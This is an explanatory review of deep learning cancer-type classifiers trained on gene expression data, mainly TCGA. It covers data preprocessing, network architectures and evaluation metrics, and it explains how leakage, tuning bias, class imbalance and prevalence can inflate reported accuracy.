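# Deep learning cancer classifiers trained on gene expression: interpretability, generalisation and the gap between reported accuracy and clinical use

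## What gene expression classifiers do and how accurate they are said to be

A gene expression classifier is a program that takes the activity levels of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, called the sample's gene expression profile, and returns a label such as "breast cancer" or "normal tissue". Over the past decade, many groups have built these classifiers from deep neural networks, which pass the profile through several layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights. Most groups have trained them on a single public collection of tumours, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). They typically report accuracies of 93% to 99% for identifying the type of cancer. Alharbi and Vakanski (2023) reviewed the field in *Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Classification Using Gene Expression Data* and found several networks with test accuracy in the high nineties, but said the methods still needed to generalise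 better.

Most of these figures come from tumours in the same collection that supplied the training data. Until the classifiers are tested on patients from other hospitals, whose samples were processed in other laboratories, we don't know how much of the 93% to 99% accuracy will carry over to them.

### From a tumour to a list of numbers

A gene is active when the cell copies its DNA into messenger RNA, which it uses to build a protein. Measuring the RNA from each gene gives a rough picture of what the tissue is doing. Laboratories have two main ways to measure it.

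A microarray is a slide carrying thousands of microscopic spots, each with a known DNA sequence fixed to it. The laboratory turns the sample's RNA into dyed DNA copies and washes them over the slide, where they stick to the spots that match them. A scanner then measures how brightly each spot glows, which gives a brightness for each gene on the slide. RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) also turns the RNA into DNA, but instead of using fixed spots, a machine determines the letters of millions of short fragments. Software assigns each fragment to the gene it came from and counts the fragments, which gives a whole number for each gene in the reference genome. Handling affects both methods. Alharbi and Vakanski list the temperature at which the copies bind and the decay of the genetic material among the factors that shift a microarray reading.

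Raw RNA-seq counts are hard to compare. A sample that the machine sequenced twice as deeply has about twice the counts, and a long gene sheds more fragments than a short one. Normalisation corrects for both. In the common unit TPM (transcripts per million), if $c_i$ is the number of fragments from gene $i$ and $\ell_i$ its length, then

$$\text{TPM}_i = 10^6 \times \frac{c_i/\ell_i}{\sum_j c_j/\ell_j}$$

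so that every sample adds up to one million. An older unit, FPKM (fragments per kilobase per million mapped reads), also corrects for length and depth but leaves the totals free to differ between samples. Neither unit repairs a sample whose RNA had partly decayed before it reached the machine.

Analysts then usually take $\log_2(\text{TPM}+1)$, because levels run from zero to many thousands and a few very active genes would otherwise dominate the rest. Levels of 0, 1 and 1,023 become 0, 1 and 10, and at the upper end each extra unit means a doubling. The TCGA files used in *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (2026), a study of gene selection, cover 19,962 protein-coding genes, hence the usual figure of "some 20,000 numbers" per tumour. They also cover about 40,700 genes of other kinds.

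TCGA holds more than 10,000 tumours of 33 types, contributed by hundreds of hospitals and studies, and about 700 normal samples, mostly tissue from beside a tumour. Researchers also often use two other collections. The International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC) gathers tumours from projects in many countries, and researchers use it mainly to test networks trained on TCGA. The Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx) measures normal tissue, mostly from donors who have died. GTEx matters because tissue beside a tumour is not quite healthy, as *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026) points out.

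### Three tasks

Papers on "cancer classification" cover three tasks. One is telling tumour from normal tissue. Pathologists normally do this with a microscope, so a clinic would want a gene test mainly for doubtful or very early cases. Researchers often use the task to look for marker genes instead. The task is also easy, at least on TCGA. Chowdhury and Kamal found that five genes per cancer type could separate stage I tumours from adjacent normal tissue almost perfectly in held-out patients, for all seven types they could test that way.

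Naming the cancer type has a clearer clinical use in cancer of unknown primary, where doctors find a cancer after it has spread and cannot identify where it began. *A Comprehensive Review of Deep Learning Applications with Multi-Omics Data* puts these cases at 3% to 5% of all cancer diagnoses and links their poor outcomes to the lack of site-specific treatment. A classifier could suggest the likely origin, or support a diagnosis that a pathologist has already made. However, TCGA consists mostly of primary tumours, while patients with an unknown primary have metastases.

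The remaining task is to assign a molecular subtype within one cancer, which clinicians would want for prognosis and the choice of treatment. The best-known example is PAM50, which uses the expression of 50 genes to sort breast tumours into luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. Because these labels are calculated from gene expression, a network that predicts them from expression is reproducing an earlier calculation. High agreement with the labels does not show that they were right for the patient.

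### How the networks work

The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron. Its input is the expression profile, written as a vector $x$ with one entry per gene. A hidden layer computes $h = \max(0,\, W_1x + b_1)$, where each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the genes, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A second set of weights turns the hidden units into one score per class, $z = W_2h + b_2$. Replacing negative values with zero allows the effect of one gene to depend on the level of another, because the two layers would otherwise reduce to a single weighted sum.

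The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss $L$ measures how bad they are:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_{\text{true}}$$

Suppose a network gives breast, lung and kidney cancer the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is 0.41 if the tumour is a breast cancer and 2.41 if it is a kidney cancer. Training goes through the labelled tumours many times, moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. With 20,000 genes and 256 hidden units, the first layer alone has 5.1 million weights, and TCGA has roughly 10,000 tumours to train them on, which is one reason many authors cut the gene list before training.

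A convolutional network needs fewer weights because it applies the same small filter at many positions. This suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, but genes have no such layout. Ramirez, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Classification of Cancer Types Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, call expression data "inherently unstructured", so anyone building a convolutional network for it has to impose an order on the genes. Lyu and Haque, in an earlier paper that Ramirez and colleagues describe, sorted 10,381 genes by chromosome, on the assumption that adjacent genes are more likely to interact, and folded the list into an image of 102 by 102 pixels with a few zeros at the end. The folding also places genes that are 102 positions apart on the list next to each other, for no biological reason.

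Bangyal, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Using transfer learning approaches to predict RNA-Seq gene expression data*, put 971 genes into 32-by-32 images to use networks already trained on photographs. They state that the grid has no biological meaning. Their conversion divides every value by about 95 and rounds it, so any expression value below about 48 becomes a black pixel. They also tried adding flipped and sheared copies of the images to the training data, a standard technique with photographs, but flipping a gene image moves each gene's value to a position that belongs to another gene.

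Other designs take their layout from biology. In *Convolutional neural network for human cancer types prediction*, the image is a map of 16,433 proteins and the known interactions between them, flattened into two dimensions. Graph networks skip the flattening and work on the links directly. In its simplest form a graph layer computes

$$y = \theta\,(I + D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2})\,x$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $W$ records which genes have a link, $D$ holds the number of links of each gene, and $\theta$ is a weight that training sets. Each gene's value thus becomes a mixture of its own level and its neighbours' levels. Ramirez and colleagues tried two kinds of link. One joined genes whose levels rose and fell together across samples (a rank correlation above 0.6), which left 3,866 genes. The other came from STRING, a database of protein interactions, and covered 4,444.

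It is doubtful that gene interaction data makes these classifiers more accurate. In *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza (2026) used interactions from STRING to distinguish 7,008 TCGA tumours from 701 normal samples. Their best graph network scored 0.978 and a plain network scored 0.972, a difference that was not significant. Adding graph layers slightly reduced performance, which they had not expected. *Text mining-based word representations for biomedical data analysis and protein-protein interaction networks* tested the value of the interactions more directly by keeping the graph's structure but shuffling the positions of the genes. This made no substantial difference to performance on several cancer datasets, so the accuracy probably does not come from the interactions the graph encodes.

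### What the accuracy figures measure

A confusion matrix shows how a classifier's labels compare with the true ones. Here is an invented one for 100 tumours:

| True type | Labelled breast | Labelled colon | Labelled rectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (80) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Colon (15) | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Rectal (5) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Accuracy is the share of all samples that the classifier labels correctly, here 96 of 100, or 96%. Recall is the same share within one class, here 100% for breast, 93% for colon and 40% for rectal cancer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls. It is only 78%, because the five rectal tumours count as much as the 80 breast tumours. Precision is the share of samples given a label that actually belong to that class. The classifier labelled three tumours rectal and was right about two, so its precision for rectal cancer is 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean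 of precision and recall, which is 0.50 for the rectal class. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across classes, and Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza's 0.978 is a macro-F1 score.

Unlike these measures, calibration uses the probabilities. If a network is well calibrated, about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight. On the same test tumours, Chowdhury and Kamal measured an error of 0.018 for a multilayer perceptron and 0.109 for a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. Many papers leave this number out, although a doctor deciding whether to act on a label would care about it.

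Which samples the score comes from also matters. A cohort is a set of patients' samples that one project collected and processed. In internal validation, the researcher tests the model on held-out samples from the same cohort that supplied the training data. Cross-validation is a form of internal validation that uses every sample for both training and testing. The researcher splits the cohort into, say, five parts (folds), trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test. In external validation, the researcher tests the finished model, unchanged, on a cohort that was not used to build it. An internal test shows how well a network handles more patients of the same kind, measured the same way, so an external test is needed to show what happens when the hospital, the laboratory or the mix of patients changes.

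### A typical result in detail

Mostavi, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional neural network models for cancer type prediction based on gene expression*, trained three convolutional networks on 10,340 tumours of 33 types and 713 normal samples from 23 tissues, using TCGA data downloaded in December 2018. They transformed expression values to $\log_2(\text{FPKM}+1)$ and removed genes with very low expression or very little variation, leaving 7,091. They kept these genes in alphabetical order and added nine zeros to bring each input to 7,100 values.

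Their first network applies filters to the list in consecutive blocks that do not overlap, because Mostavi and colleagues had no reason to think that alphabetical neighbours were related. The second arranges the list in a 100 by 71 grid and treats it as an image. The third uses the same grid with two sets of filters, one as long as a row and one as tall as a column. All three are small. The first has about 211,000 weights, compared with 26 million in their reconstruction of Lyu and Haque's network. They chose the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number and size of the filters) by comparing results on held-out TCGA samples, then ran five-fold cross-validation six times.

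The networks scored 95.5%, 94.9% and 95.7% on tumours alone. Mostavi and colleagues then tested the first network, which had been trained without normal samples, on all 713 normal samples. It labelled 19 of the 23 normal tissues as the matching cancer, for example normal kidney as kidney cancer and normal liver as liver cancer, so it had largely learned to recognise organs.

To address this, the authors added "normal" as a 34th class and trained again. Accuracy fell to between 93.9% and 95.0%, the figures in the paper's abstract. The authors' claim that the new class removes the influence of the tissue of origin seems too strong. The extra class forces a network to find some difference between tumour and normal tissue, but the network can still use ordinary kidney genes to tell a kidney tumour from a liver tumour.

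Error rates varied widely between cancer types. Recall for rectal cancer was 48.8%, because the network labelled most of the other rectal tumours as colon cancer. A version of the first network classified breast cancer subtypes with 88.4% accuracy on a dataset of 864 tumours. Its recall ranged from 98% for basal-like tumours to 46% for the 26 normal-like ones, and its balanced accuracy, the average recall across the five subtypes, is about 80%.

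Mostavi and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise to each gene, and accuracy held up until the noise reached 75% of the gene's average level. But independent noise in each gene largely cancels out over 7,000 genes. The experiment does not simulate a change of laboratory, which can shift many genes in the same direction. The paper includes no test on a cohort from outside TCGA.

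### Other published figures

Recent papers report similar or higher accuracy. In *A Novel cVAE-Augmented Deep Learning Framework for Pan-Cancer RNA-Seq Classification*, Polepalli (2025) trained a multilayer perceptron on real tumours and an equal number of synthetic ones generated by a second network. Polepalli credits the synthetic tumours with a large gain but gives no accuracy for the perceptron without them. *A novel statistical feature selection framework for biomarker discovery and cancer classification* reports the highest figure in the table below, using 1,205 genes chosen before training, and a very low calibration error of 0.002.

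*Enhancing Cancer Classification from RNA Sequencing Data Using Deep Learning* (2025) is one of the few studies that does not rely on TCGA. It used 17 small datasets and reported 100% accuracy on each, where the task was mostly to separate tumour from normal tissue. When the datasets were merged and the task was to distinguish seven cancer types and normal tissue, accuracy was 91%. That figure may be too high, because it was measured on the same validation samples used to choose which version of the network to keep.

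| Work | Classes and samples | Network | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostavi and colleagues | 33 types and normal; 11,053 | Convolutional | Five-fold cross-validation, repeated six times | 93.9–95.0% |
| Ramirez and colleagues | 33 types and normal; 11,071 | Graph | Five-fold cross-validation | 89.9–94.7% |
| Polepalli | 5 types; 801 | Multilayer perceptron | Random split, 161 held out | 98.1% |
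| *A novel statistical feature selection framework for biomarker discovery and cancer classification* | 10 types; 4,068 | Deep network on selected genes | Held-out part of TCGA | 99.3% (balanced 98.8%) |
| *Enhancing Cancer Classification from RNA Sequencing Data Using Deep Learning* | 7 types and normal; 640 | Convolutional | Random tenth of 17 merged datasets | 91% |
| Bangyal and colleagues | 5 types; 2,086 | Image network, pretrained on photographs | Random 70–30 split | 95% |
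| Chowdhury and Kamal | 33 types; 10,469 | Multilayer perceptron | Random 20% of patients, set aside | Balanced 93.6% |

Every test in the table is internal. Chowdhury and Kamal list some external tests in which accuracy fell. The accuracy of a network by Divate and colleagues fell from 97% on TCGA tumours to 91% on ICGC tumours, and CUP-AI-Dx, a classifier for cancers of unknown primary, scored 87% and 72% in two clinical cohorts.

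The percentages in the table are not comparable with one another either, because they depend heavily on which cancers each study included. Polepalli's five types come from five different organs (breast, colon, kidney, lung and prostate), and the network made three mistakes in 161. Bangyal and colleagues also had five types, but two of them were lung cancers.

Organs matter so much because a tumour keeps much of the gene activity of the cells it grew from. *Cell-of-Origin Patterns Dominate the Molecular Classification of 10,000 Tumors* (2018) grouped the TCGA tumours by molecular similarity. The groups mostly followed tissue, cell type or place in the body, whether the data were messenger RNA, proteins or chemical marks on the DNA. *Clustering Digestive Tract Tumors Using Transcriptomic and Mutation Data* describes the same pattern among cancers of the digestive tract. Almost any method can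 therefore easily tell a prostate tumour from a brain tumour, and an average accuracy across 33 cancer types includes many distinctions of this kind.

A few closely related cancers are the hardest to tell apart. Chowdhury and Kamal measured how often their classifier, a plain logistic regression, confused related cancers. The rate was 19% between colon and rectal cancer and 10% between stomach and oesophageal cancer, but under 4% among the kidney cancers and between the two main lung cancers.

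## How an accuracy estimate can be too high: theory and simulation

The internal tests in the table above are fair only if the held-out samples played no part in building the classifier. Keeping them out is difficult because each sample has thousands of measurements, some of which will match the labels by chance. In the early 2000s, statisticians found that many published microarray studies had failed to do so.

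### How a plane can separate random labels

Three samples plotted by the levels of two genes form a triangle, and a straight line can separate "tumour" from "normal" however the corners are labelled. With a fourth sample, a line fails for two of the 16 possible labellings. A third gene makes the plot three-dimensional, and a plane can then separate the two groups under all 16. In general, a plane in $N-1$ or more dimensions can separate $N$ points under every possible labelling if the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane (once there are three or more genes), and so on. Random measurement noise practically guarantees this.

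Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the separable labellings for any number of points. With $d$ genes the count is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a plane that separates an existing labelling can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives one. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(N,d-1)$ of the old labellings give two. Therefore $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

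The formula gives all $2^N$ labellings when $N \le d+1$ and exactly half of them when $N = 2(d+1)$, which is two samples for each adjustable weight (one weight per gene, plus one that shifts the plane). With thousands of genes, the share drops from nearly all to nearly none close to that point. Mostavi and colleagues had 10,340 tumours and 7,091 genes, or about 1.5 tumours per weight. If a coin toss had assigned each tumour to one of two groups, a plane could almost certainly have separated the groups without error.

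Cover also considered new samples, and called one ambiguous if two planes that both fit the training samples put it on opposite sides. When there are no more training samples than genes, every new sample is ambiguous. Real classifiers do better than this suggests because tumours of one type cluster together and because many training methods place the plane near the middle of the gap. Cover deliberately left both factors out of the analysis. Still, a perfect score on the training samples is no evidence that a classifier works, so the evidence has to come from the test samples.

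### Choosing genes before cross-validation

Single genes can also appear to distinguish tumours from normal samples by chance. If five tumours and five normal samples are ranked by a gene whose readings are pure noise, the tumours can fall among the ten ranks in 252 equally likely ways, two of which put all the tumours at one end. The gene therefore separates the classes perfectly with probability 2/252, or 0.8%, and about 159 of 20,000 noise genes would be expected to do so. With ten samples per class, the expected number falls to 0.2. Weaker chance differences remain in larger datasets. In two groups of 100 samples, the most extreme of 20,000 noise genes typically differs between the groups by more than half a standard deviation.

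Now suppose a researcher does not know that these genes are noise and wants to cross-validate a classifier in five folds, each with one tumour and one normal sample. A common mistake runs like this:

1. Choose the 159 genes that separate all ten samples.
2. Set one fold aside. For each gene, put a cut-off halfway between the closest tumour and normal sample that remain.
3. Give each held-out sample the label that most of the 159 genes indicate.
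4. Repeat for the other four folds.

This gives an accuracy of 100%. A held-out sample can fall on the wrong side of a gene's cut-off only if, for that gene, it was the sample in its class nearest to the other class, which is true for only about a fifth of the genes.

The correct order is to set the fold aside first and then choose genes using the eight remaining samples. A noise gene separates the four samples in one class from the four in the other with probability 2/70, so about 571 genes qualify. The held-out samples fall on either side of the cut-offs at random, and accuracy averages 50%. The 159 genes from the first procedure are those of the 571 for which the held-out pair also happened to fall on the correct sides. By choosing genes on all ten samples, the researcher used the test labels to discard the other 400 or so. Retraining the classifier in every fold does not correct this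 error, which is an example of data leakage, in which information about the test samples is used to build the model.

Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, warned that randomly varying genes can seem to differ between classes, and they simulated the consequences. They generated 20 profiles of 6,000 random values, called ten of them class 1 and ten class 2, and repeated this for many datasets. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every sample is a fold of its own. An honest estimate should come out near ten errors in 20. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, reports the results:

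| How they estimated the error | Result on random data |
|---|---|
| Testing on the training samples | No errors in 98.2% of datasets |
| Leave-one-out, genes chosen once on all 20 samples | No errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Leave-one-out, genes chosen again each time | Median of 11 errors (range 0 to 20) |

Cross-validation after gene selection was thus almost as misleading as no cross-validation. The range in the last row shows that, with 20 samples, even the correct method occasionally gave a perfect score on noise.

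Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, had already found the same problem in real data. They used two datasets, one with 40 colon tumours and 22 normal samples measured on 2,000 genes, the other with 72 leukaemias of two types measured on 7,129 genes. For one classifier, they added genes one at a time, keeping whichever most reduced the leave-one-out error. With three genes, that error was 6.5% for colon and zero for leukaemia. When they repeated the gene selection inside each of ten folds, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%.

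They also tested a support vector machine, which looks for the plane with the widest gap between the classes, and repeatedly dropped the genes with the smallest weights. Across 50 random splits of the colon samples into halves, its error on the held-out half stayed above 15% however many genes they kept. Cross-validation gave a similar error when they selected genes inside the folds. They then shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so that there was nothing to learn. When they chose genes beforehand, the leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. With selection inside the folds, it was 40% to 45%, about what guessing gives when 40 of 62 samples are tumours.

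Ambroise and McLachlan also found that the bias almost disappeared when they removed six of the colon samples, whose labels were doubtful. They point out that this is hardly surprising, because almost any set of genes can classify the remaining samples well once the difficult ones are gone.

Gene selection is the best-known source of leakage, but any step that learns from the data can cause it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recreates the gene-selection error, and accuracy falls from 93.3% to 51.7% once selection moves inside the folds. It lists other steps that belong inside the folds, including filling in missing values, normalisation, rebalancing the classes, generating extra training samples and calibrating the predicted probabilities. In a cancer microbiome study later retracted by its journal, normalisation had marked samples with their cancer type. A conversion that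 uses only a sample's own values, such as $\log_2(\text{TPM}+1)$, is safe before the split. Dropping genes that vary little across the whole dataset is less clearly safe. It uses no labels, but *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) cites work by Moscovich and Rosset in which such filters biased cross-validation, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards.

### Reporting the best of many models

A researcher who selects genes correctly can still get too good a score by trying many settings and reporting the best. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple argument. Suppose $K$ settings are all equally good, and each error estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true error. If the estimates are independent, the lowest falls below the true error with probability

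$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K$$

which is already 99.9% for ten settings. In practice the estimates come from the same samples and tend to be wrong together, so the probability is lower, but the direction of the bias is the same.

To measure it, Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 samples in each of two classes and 6,000 random values per sample. On each dataset they tuned a classifier called shrunken centroids, which compares a sample with the average profile of each class and has a setting for how strongly to play down weak genes. The best setting had an average cross-validated error of 37.8%, although the true error was 50%. A support vector machine with two settings had an average error of 41.7%, even though they chose its genes inside the cross-validation loop. With both classifiers, the estimated error was more than 20 percentage points too low in over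 a fifth of the datasets.

Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run a complete cross-validation on the remaining samples for each candidate setting, choosing genes anew in every inner training set, and pick the setting with the lowest error.
3. Rebuild the classifier with that setting on all the remaining samples.
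4. Test it on the outer fold, then repeat for the other outer folds and average the errors.

Each round may end with different genes and settings, so the result describes the whole procedure for building a classifier. The classifier to use on patients comes from running that procedure on all the samples. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone had described the same method earlier, but researchers still tended to report the best-performing model's error from the selection stage. One reason may be the amount of computation required, since with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, a group has to train its network 505 times.

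For shrunken centroids on random data, the nested estimate of the error rate averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but a larger training set would not help on pure noise. A more likely cause is that leaving out one sample makes its class the smaller one, 19 against 20, which biases the classifier towards the other class.

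Properly computed estimates from small studies can also overstate the error when the data contain a real signal. Simon's *Myths about the Development and Validation of Predictive Classifiers* presents a simulation with 40 cases and ten genes chosen from 5,000, in which the true error was 7.8%. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave 9.2% on average, five-fold cross-validation 16.1%, and training on one half and testing on the other 34.5%.

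Researchers can also choose between kinds of classifier. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, shuffled the labels of the same colon data and of 102 prostate samples, then applied 124 variants of ten common methods to each dataset. The lowest of the 124 errors was typically 31% for colon and 41% for prostate. Most of the bias came from picking the best of the ten methods rather than from choosing their settings. On the real colon labels, the best variant had an error of 11%. Boulesteix and Strobl recommend reporting such a figure alongside the lowest error from the same search on shuffled labels, in this case 31%.

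They also repeated the search on random subsets of the real data, down to 60% of the samples, and the lowest error hardly changed. Each classifier should get worse with fewer samples, but the error estimates also vary more, so the lowest estimate tends to fall further below the true error. A small study that tries many methods can therefore report as good a result as a larger one.

### How large the errors are in real studies

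We cannot tell from the theory or the simulations how far off a given published accuracy is. Accuracy can be exaggerated most when the data are pure noise, because every correct prediction is then luck, and less when the classes really differ. In the data of Ambroise and McLachlan, the gap was about nine percentage points for colon cancer and five for leukaemia. Simon describes a larger gap in a study predicting which breast cancers would spread within five years. Among patients who stayed disease-free, the error was 27% with improper cross-validation and 41% with proper cross-validation, and the 41% appeared only in supplementary results on a website.

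*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) covers 2,047 benchmark datasets. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. In the 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten samples, leaky feature selection raised AUC by an average of 0.018. This effect is small, but the average may understate the effect in gene expression studies, where the ratio of features to samples can be far above that threshold. TCGA has about two protein-coding genes per tumour, and the colon data have 32 genes per sample.

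Tuning bias should be small for overall accuracy on TCGA, because random error in the estimates limits how large the bias can be. This error is about 8 percentage points for a classifier that guesses on 40 samples, and about 0.2 points for one that is 95% accurate on 10,340 tumours. The bias can be larger for rare cancers. TCGA has only 35 cholangiocarcinomas (bile duct cancers), so a few cases can noticeably change the recall for that class.

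Leakage of this kind is also avoidable. In *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, every step that used the labels took place inside the training folds. The researchers set aside 2,095 patients as a test set and used it only once, after fixing all their choices. Balanced accuracy over the 33 cancer types was still 94% with 1,000 genes, so leaky gene selection cannot be the main reason classifiers score so highly on TCGA. However, nested selection does not correct for differences between hospitals that correlate with cancer type, because these are present in both the training and test folds.

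### Class balance

An accuracy estimate can be free of leakage and still overstate how well a classifier performs. In the TCGA data that Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza used, 90.9% of the samples are tumours, so a program that always answers "tumour" would have an accuracy of 90.9%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and its macro-F1 would be 0.48, compared with 0.978 for their best network. Accuracy on such a task is only meaningful when compared with the share of samples in the largest class.

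Boulesteix and Strobl's neural networks, which had one hidden layer, misclassified 34% to 37% of samples in the colon data. Always answering "tumour" would misclassify 35%. The networks did about as badly when the labels were shuffled, so they had probably learned nothing useful from the genes.

Kim, Zaim and Subbian, in *Assessing Reproducibility and Veracity across Machine Learning Techniques in Biomedicine*, name class imbalance as a limitation of their own tumour-against-normal models on TCGA. They considered using only matched pairs of tumour and normal tissue but decided this would leave too few samples. They report a test error of 8.3% for bladder cancer, with 58.4% of one class and 88.5% of the other labelled correctly. These figures cannot all be right, because the overall error must lie between the two classes' error rates, 11.5% and 41.6%. A confusion matrix would have let readers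 find the mistake.

### Prevalence

For a doctor who receives a positive result, what matters is the precision of the test, and this depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a test detects 98% of cancers (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and clears 98% of people without cancer (its specificity). If a share $\pi$ of the people tested have cancer, the precision is

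$$\frac{0.98\,\pi}{0.98\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)}$$

A test that correctly classifies 98% of people with cancer and 98% of people without it is 98% accurate however common cancer is, but its positive results are less reliable when cancer is rare. If half of 10,000 people have cancer, the test detects 4,900 of the 5,000 cancers and gives 100 false positives, so 98% of positive results are correct. If 1% have cancer, it detects 98 of the 100 cancers but gives 198 false positives, so only 33% of positive results are correct.

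With the mix of cancer and non-cancer samples in Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza's data, a positive result from the same test would be right 99.8% of the time. Precision measured on TCGA is therefore a poor guide to precision in a clinic where most samples are benign. The calculation keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is optimistic if the clinic sends only early or doubtful cases for testing.

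The same arithmetic applies to naming the cancer type. Breast cancers make up about a tenth of the tumours in TCGA, and a network trained on TCGA will tend to predict probabilities that reflect that mix. Patients with cancers of unknown primary have a different mix of tumours, so the network's precision and calibration would change even if it recognised each type as well as it does in TCGA.

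## Benchmarks of training settings and simpler models

Even when a network's accuracy is estimated fairly, some of it may come from a lucky choice of training settings, and a simpler classifier might have done as well. In *Assessment of deep learning and transfer learning for cancer prediction*, Hanczar, Bourgeais and Zehraoui (2022) trained about 93,000 multilayer perceptrons on 22 tasks to study both possibilities.

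Twelve of the tasks used 16,709 microarray samples pooled from many public experiments. About a quarter of these samples came from cell lines (cells grown in laboratory culture), and the rest came from patients. Each task was to separate cancer from non-cancer, either in all tissues together or in one of 11 tissues. The other ten tasks used 6,450 TCGA samples. Nine of them were to separate cancer from normal tissue, and one was to identify which of 11 cancer types a sample was.

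### Which settings matter

Hanczar and colleagues chose all of each network's settings at random, including the number of hidden layers (1 to 20) and the number of units per layer (20 to 2,000). They trained each network on 80% of the training samples and measured its accuracy on the remaining 20%. They did this more than 10,000 times for each of the three tasks that covered all tissues.

Typical accuracy differed by less than 2% between the best and worst network depths, and by less than 1% between layer sizes. The best networks had four or five hidden layers, and accuracy declined beyond five on two of the three tasks. Residual connections, which carry signals past a layer and usually make very deep networks easier to train, did not help.

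Dropout and weight penalties, two standard protections against overfitting, did not help either. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. A weight penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2) to the loss. Neither method changed the accuracy at weak settings, and both lowered it at strong ones. This is surprising for networks with far more weights than training samples. Part of the explanation may be that the best networks calculated each update of the weights from a batch of only 8 or 32 samples. Small batches make the updates noisy, which can itself limit overfitting.

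The combination of learning rate and optimiser did matter. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the optimiser is the rule for calculating the update. Hanczar and colleagues tried stochastic gradient descent (SGD), RMSprop and Adam. All three could reach the best accuracy, but RMSprop and Adam needed a much lower learning rate than SGD. At some learning rates, networks trained with RMSprop or Adam either did well or failed completely, with little in between. SGD failed only at extreme learning rates.

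### Why RMSprop and Adam need a lower learning rate

For each weight $w$, training calculates a gradient $g$, which is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. With learning rate $\eta$, SGD makes the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

so a small gradient gives a small step. Hanczar and colleagues also used momentum, which adds part of the previous steps, but the steps still shrink as the gradients do. RMSprop divides the gradient by its own recent size:

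$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\beta$ sets how slowly it changes. If the gradient is steady, $g/\sqrt{v}$ is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about $\eta$ however small the gradient is. Adam uses the same division and adds momentum.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a steady gradient of 0.001, SGD without momentum changes a weight by 0.0001 per step, while RMSprop changes it by 0.1, a thousand times as much. In a network with 20,000 input genes, a common initialisation method sets the first-layer weights to around 0.01, so one RMSprop step changes a weight by ten times its original size. Each hidden unit then sums the effects of these changes across all 20,000 genes.

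A step this large can leave a hidden unit with a negative sum for every sample. The unit then always outputs zero, and because its gradients are also zero, later updates cannot make it active again. If this happens to a whole layer, the network gives the same answer for every sample. Hanczar and colleagues did not examine the failed networks, but this would explain why the results were all or nothing.

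### Simpler models also depend on their settings

Logistic regression is in effect a neural network without hidden layers, which converts a weighted sum of gene expression values into a probability. In *Optimizer’s dilemma*, Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024) used it to predict whether a TCGA tumour had a mutation in each of 84 cancer genes, from the expression of 16,148 genes. They included an L1 (LASSO) penalty, which selects genes by setting many weights to exactly zero. They fitted the models with two solvers from the same software library: liblinear, which adjusts one weight at a time, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

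Although both solvers minimise the same kind of loss, the best liblinear models generally used fewer than 2,500 genes, while the best SGD models mostly used many more. When Crawford and colleagues weakened the penalty, performance fell with liblinear but suffered little with SGD. A researcher would therefore conclude that selecting genes is essential with liblinear but unnecessary with SGD. The likely reason for the difference is that SGD stopped short of the minimum. Under a weak penalty, the training loss fell almost to zero with liblinear but stayed fairly high with SGD.

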